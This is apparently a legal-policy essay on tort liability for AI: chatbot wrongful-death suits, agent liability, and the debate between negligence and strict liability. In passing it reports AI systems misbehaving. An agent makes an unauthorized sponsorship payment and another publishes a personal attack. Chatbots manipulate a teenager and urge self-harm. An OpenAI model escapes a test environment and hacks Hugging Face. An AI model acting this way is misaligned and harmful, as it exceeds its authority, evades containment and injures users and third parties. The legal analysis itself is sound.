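Courts have not definitively settled the point. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it telling that Character.AI, facing a suit over a teenager's death, had not raised Section 230. Skorup's arguments about Section 230 and AI concern platforms that host user-made content. His Cato colleague David Inserra (2026) discusses the statute's future with AI in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, but Inserra's views are not evidence of Skorup's.

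### The chatbot lawsuits and the First Amendment

Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of its chatbots, which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies. Of the claims listed in *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, product liability, negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress are torts. Unjust enrichment is judge-made but is not a tort, and the claim of deceptive trade practices rests on a Florida statute. For wrongful death, the family must prove a tort, but it can sue only because legislatures created the action, since the old common law gave relatives nothing when the victim died.

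On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the tort claims on First Amendment grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed her reasoning or a jury divided the blame.

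Her distinction between design and content will be hard to maintain. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, defends it but admits the difficulty. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative talk, the defect is the talk itself. A commentary from AEI argues that Garcia's case was always about words, and that those words deserve the protection the Supreme Court gave video games in 2011. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief arguing that the chatbot's output is not protected speech.

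*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes two foragers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in 1988, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost in 1991, when a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. If courts treat the medicine chatbot like the mushroom guide, the patient's design claim fails. The comparison is weak, however, because the publisher did not write the book, and the developer's position is closer to that of the book's author.

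In his writing on AI, Skorup defends First Amendment protection for people who make deepfakes and platforms that choose what to host. Protecting a model's output when no person chose the words would go further. A court can also treat the output as speech and still apply tort law to it, as a Georgia court did in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. In May 2025 OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law, without needing conduit protection or Section 230. The judge ruled for the company partly because the host, a public figure, could not show negligence or actual malice.

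The user's own fault is at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's parents sued in a California court, bringing tort claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, along with a wrongful death claim and one under the state's unfair competition statute. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the death at least in part to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which relieved others of liability, but they have long made exceptions. They also judge a 16-year-old's care by what can be expected at that age. A company that knows teenagers ignore its terms will struggle to argue that their use was unforeseeable. By February 2026, according to Dobson Santiago, California had coordinated roughly a dozen such suits against OpenAI.

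State attorneys general can act without bringing a tort claim. Under state consumer-protection statutes, they can usually seek penalties and a court order without proving how much of any one injury a company caused, so the user's share of the blame hardly matters. Bloomberg Government reports that in the summer of 2025 a coalition of attorneys general wrote to major technology companies and promised to hold them accountable for knowingly harming minors.

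### Agents that choose their own route

The patient could point to a mistake by each company. That is harder with an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps on its own. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had not authorized the payment, and the developer could not have foreseen that particular deal. In another case, an agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and its operator had not reviewed the post.

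Yao proposes that courts examine the agent's log and classify the step that caused the harm. If the agent pursued the user's goal by unauthorized means, as in Davos, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is not generally liable for the contractor's methods. Liability then moves toward the developer or deployer that let the agent make commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, though a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay would share the blame. If the agent drifted to a goal the user never set, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for a personal errand, for which the employer is not liable. The developer would then be liable for a defective design.

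The comparisons better explain why the user might escape liability than why the developer should pay. A contractor or a wayward employee remains personally liable, but an AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it. Yao fills the gap with product liability, which usually requires proof that a safer design was available. Yao suggests designs with confirmation before risky acts, displayed uncertainty, periodic checks against the user's goals and tamper-evident logs. If a company controls the logging and the records are missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt the company's case. Even a perfect log might not help the man in Davos, because courts seldom compensate purely financial losses like his in negligence cases. Under a California statute, AB 316, defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability simply because it acted autonomously.

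Even with a full log, nobody may be able to explain why the model did what it did. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that this need not defeat a claim, because the main tests in tort law are objective. They depend on whether the defendant behaved reasonably or the design was defective, not on how the AI reached its decision. The patient has to show that the answer was wrong, that a reasonable developer would have added the check and that the check would have caught the error. She does not have to show why the model wrote "daily". This is a good answer on whether the developer is liable, but it gives a jury less help in choosing between a 50 percent share of fault and a 30 percent share.

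Abraham and Sharkey think the harder problem is choosing among liability rules. They argue that different uses of AI call for different rules, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and rules made by legislatures. Courts, in their view, should not treat all AI as a product, treat all of it as a service, or give all of it immunity modeled on Section 230. Judges could in principle choose the rules case by case, as Skorup's method would have them do, but that would run against the centuries-long movement of tort law from many specialized rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care.

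## Negligence compared with strict liability for AI

Among people worried about AI catastrophes, the main proposal for strict liability comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. Like defenders of negligence, he wants to rely on courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. He disagrees with defenders of negligence about the standard of liability, and he wants legislatures to change more of the law.

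### Weil's proposal

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, begins with harms too large to compensate. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion. There might be no working court to sue in after the worst catastrophes. Weil believes most of the expected harm from AI comes from cases like these, so the prospect of paying damages does too little to prevent it.

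Weil would have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and so impose strict liability. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and carries a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. He thinks frontier training is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power, so the key issue is the size of the risk.

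Weil would also change punitive damages, which courts now add to compensation mainly to punish malice or reckless indifference. He would allow them without either, and set them to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. In a hypothetical example, releasing an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, which the developer could never pay for. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $5 million. If the accident happens, the court adds $500 million in punitive damages to the $50 million in compensation. A 1 percent chance of paying $500 million is an expected cost of $5 million, so the developer has to consider the catastrophe when deciding whether to release the system.

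Nobody can measure the 1 in 100,000 figure, and a tenfold error in it produces a tenfold error in the award. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. Legislatures cannot repeal that limit because it comes from the Constitution. The hypothetical award is ten times the compensation, and it would be a hundred times if the accident had cost only $5 million.

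Courts could adopt strict liability and the new punitive damages themselves, but three of Weil's other proposals would need a statute: compulsory liability insurance, an AI safety fund financed from punitive damages, and an announcement of the stricter rules before the first case in which they might apply. His revision of the paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Judging by its subtitle, it keeps both strict liability and punitive damages.

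### One accident under both rules

Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident, and a $200,000 precaution would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. The precaution reduces the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000. It saves $400,000, twice its cost, so leaving it out is negligent. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. The victims therefore bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm, which the developer would bear under strict liability.

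Under either rule, a developer that can pay any judgment would never release without the precaution. But the rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release. If the release is worth $250,000 to the developer before these costs, the developer makes $50,000 under negligence and loses $50,000 under strict liability, so it releases only under negligence.

Strict liability gives the better result if the developer's $250,000 is the only benefit of the release, because the release costs $300,000 in precautions and expected injuries. But if users and the public gain more than $50,000 that the developer cannot charge for, canceling the release leaves people worse off overall. Whether strict liability is a good idea therefore depends heavily on the size of those uncaptured benefits.

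### What Skorup's writings imply

Skorup does not appear to have answered Weil or other advocates of strict liability for AI. His published views suggest he would prefer negligence, but that is an inference.

Skorup and Huddleston gave weight to benefits that a company might withhold for fear of liability, both when they argued for conduit protection and when they argued for exempting automated vehicles from some safety standards. Skorup would probably also object to punitive damages based on a catastrophe that never happened. He criticized California's AB 2839 for inviting a flood of lawsuits, and he rejects the scenario in which an AGI sets out to exterminate humanity, so he would likely dispute a jury's estimate of its probability.

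Skorup and Weil probably disagree most about compulsory insurance, because it would require a developer to satisfy an insurer before anyone had been hurt. Skorup accepts some statutes on liability, but the one he praises most, Section 230, reduced liability. However, he might judge a model that helps someone make a pathogen quite differently from a newspaper that reprints a false dispatch.

### The case for keeping negligence

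Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a student learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the model's developer would have to pay for the theft. A developer would similarly have reason to make its model refuse questions about medicine doses, because it would pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm and earn little from the many people the answers helped. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful products, such as vaccines, off the market. The R Street Institute fears the same for AI, but it blames litigation in general, so its argument also counts against negligence suits.

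Weil would make developers pay for the harm and have the government subsidize AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer could accept a general subsidy and still make its model refuse to answer the medicine question. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change that, and no legislature is likely to design one. This reply is convincing for ordinary chatbots.

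It is less convincing for a rule limited to exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Here Ramakrishnan relies more on doctrine. Courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item, such as a gun, as an abnormally dangerous activity. Frontier development may also become common as more companies learn to do it. And judges would struggle to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, but one that finds flaws in sophisticated code is also useful to the people who fix them.

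Weil criticizes negligence on different grounds in his July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. He argues that if no known precaution could have prevented a model's behavior, a court cannot find negligence and the victim gets no compensation. Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law, because a court can find that releasing the model was itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI company that had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

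A court following this approach might find even the careful $250,000 release negligent, and the two rules would then lead to the same decision. But the court would have to know what the release was worth to everyone, and judges sometimes decline to ask whether a company should have sold a product at all. Ramakrishnan's answer works best for a model whose dangers plainly outweigh its uses.

Weil also complains that causation is hard to prove when nobody can trace how a model works. A victim who proves that the developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan responds that courts have often relaxed this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed causation to be inferred where the defendant's act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then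 happened.

Ramakrishnan wants to change negligence law. His wider duty of care would let a customer sue over fraud by a carelessly released AI sales agent, even though the loss is purely financial. His malfunction doctrine would let a jury infer that a developer was careless solely from a conversation in which its chatbot urged a user to kill himself.

In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took care. Ramakrishnan points out that victims may have trouble finding expert witnesses, since many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, and some probably still own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. The stronger version comes close to strict liability in practice, although a developer could still win by showing that it was careful.

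### Developers that cannot pay

Now suppose the developer has only $10 million. Under strict liability, if it omits the precaution, it has a 1 percent chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $100,000. The precaution would cut that to $20,000, but the developer would be spending $200,000 to save $80,000, so it omits the precaution. Negligence also gives it too little incentive, because avoiding liability by taking the precaution would save it only $100,000, less than the $200,000 the precaution costs.

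| Developer's expected profit | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, takes the precaution | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Can pay in full, omits it | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Has $10 million, takes the precaution | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Has $10 million, omits it | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Under either rule, then, the poorer developer releases the model without the precaution and exposes other people to $500,000 of expected harm.

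Ramakrishnan argues that negligence often gives better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. With these figures the advantage is modest, since the precaution becomes worthwhile once the developer has $20 million under negligence and $25 million under strict liability. The advantage is much larger when a precaution limits the size of a disaster instead of its probability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability either disaster ruins the company, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. The safer release might save the company under negligence by persuading a jury that it was careful.

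Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive under both rules. If the developer must carry $50 million of coverage and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the precaution cuts the premium from $500,000 to $100,000 under strict liability and to almost nothing under negligence. Either saving exceeds the precaution's $200,000 cost. Weil's case for insurance therefore does not depend on his case for strict liability.

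Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also proposes that insurers do much of the inspecting, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. They would base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would reassess the risk when a developer began a new frontier training run or released a model for anyone to download. Insurers lack a long record of AI losses, but Weil notes that they covered satellite launches before they had a record of launch losses. He accepts that a company unable to afford its premium may have to slow down or change course.

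*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) finds that insurance and no-fault liability generally work well together. One reason it gives is that insurers have sometimes helped their customers argue their way out of liability, which is harder when fault is irrelevant. But broader liability is harder to insure. Courts have declined to hold makers of sound component parts strictly liable for defective products built from them, partly because, as Ramakrishnan notes, nobody can insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might use a part. A general-purpose AI model has even more possible uses than a component part.

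### Catastrophes and near misses

Insurers can run out of money too. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that no private pool of capital could cover an AI catastrophe of that size. For larger harms, he suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of a catastrophe caused by any of them, much as nuclear reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government could cover some losses beyond that.

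Weil's punitive damages are meant to deter the remaining catastrophes, but a court can award them only after a smaller accident. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil thinks the gravest scenarios would also involve weakened safeguards and breached containment. Hugging Face could at least try to sue. If the last barrier had held, there would have been no injured plaintiff, even if OpenAI had been just as careless. Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones.

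A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the earlier example of a release that risked $500 million in punitive damages, cutting the accident's chance from 1 percent to 0.2 percent would save the developer $4.4 million in expected damages, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1 in 100,000. Weil recognizes this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This limit is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate another uncertain quantity.

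An economic model supports part of Weil's approach. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua find that making companies pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can benefit society by discouraging them from making products too autonomous, even when it sets back research. But when companies can aim research at extreme risks, liability cannot be fully efficient. In a closely related paper, Chen and colleagues conclude that regulation limiting those risks can do better. That finding is theoretical, and a real regulator would still have to know what to limit.

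Ramakrishnan now puts more weight on regulation than he once did. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He also worries that a developer facing a ruinous judgment would take bigger risks, racing to build something valuable enough to pay it off. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate dangers, or make their directors personally liable after a catastrophe, but he doubts this would be enough.

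### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorize several competing private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models but would remain subject to civil rights and consumer protection law. Ball would leave robots and self-driving cars under existing law, which he tentatively considers adequate, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could still sue.

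The protection would be worth more to a careful developer under strict liability than under negligence. If a user's misuse caused the $50 million accident, a developer that had taken the precaution would avoid $100,000 in expected damages under strict liability. Under negligence it should owe nothing anyway, so it would avoid only legal costs and the risk of a mistaken verdict. Stricter liability might therefore bring more developers into Ball's scheme.

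Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own certifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. He also thinks a developer with legal protection will do what the certificate requires and little more. Ball's plan includes government oversight and safeguards against a race to the bottom, but Weil answers that a government expert enough to police the certifiers would need them much less.

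A California bill along these lines, SB 813, failed in 2026. The same year, Connecticut enacted a pilot program that lets the state approve up to five certifying bodies. Certification there will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. Negligence law already treats compliance with a safety standard in much the same way.
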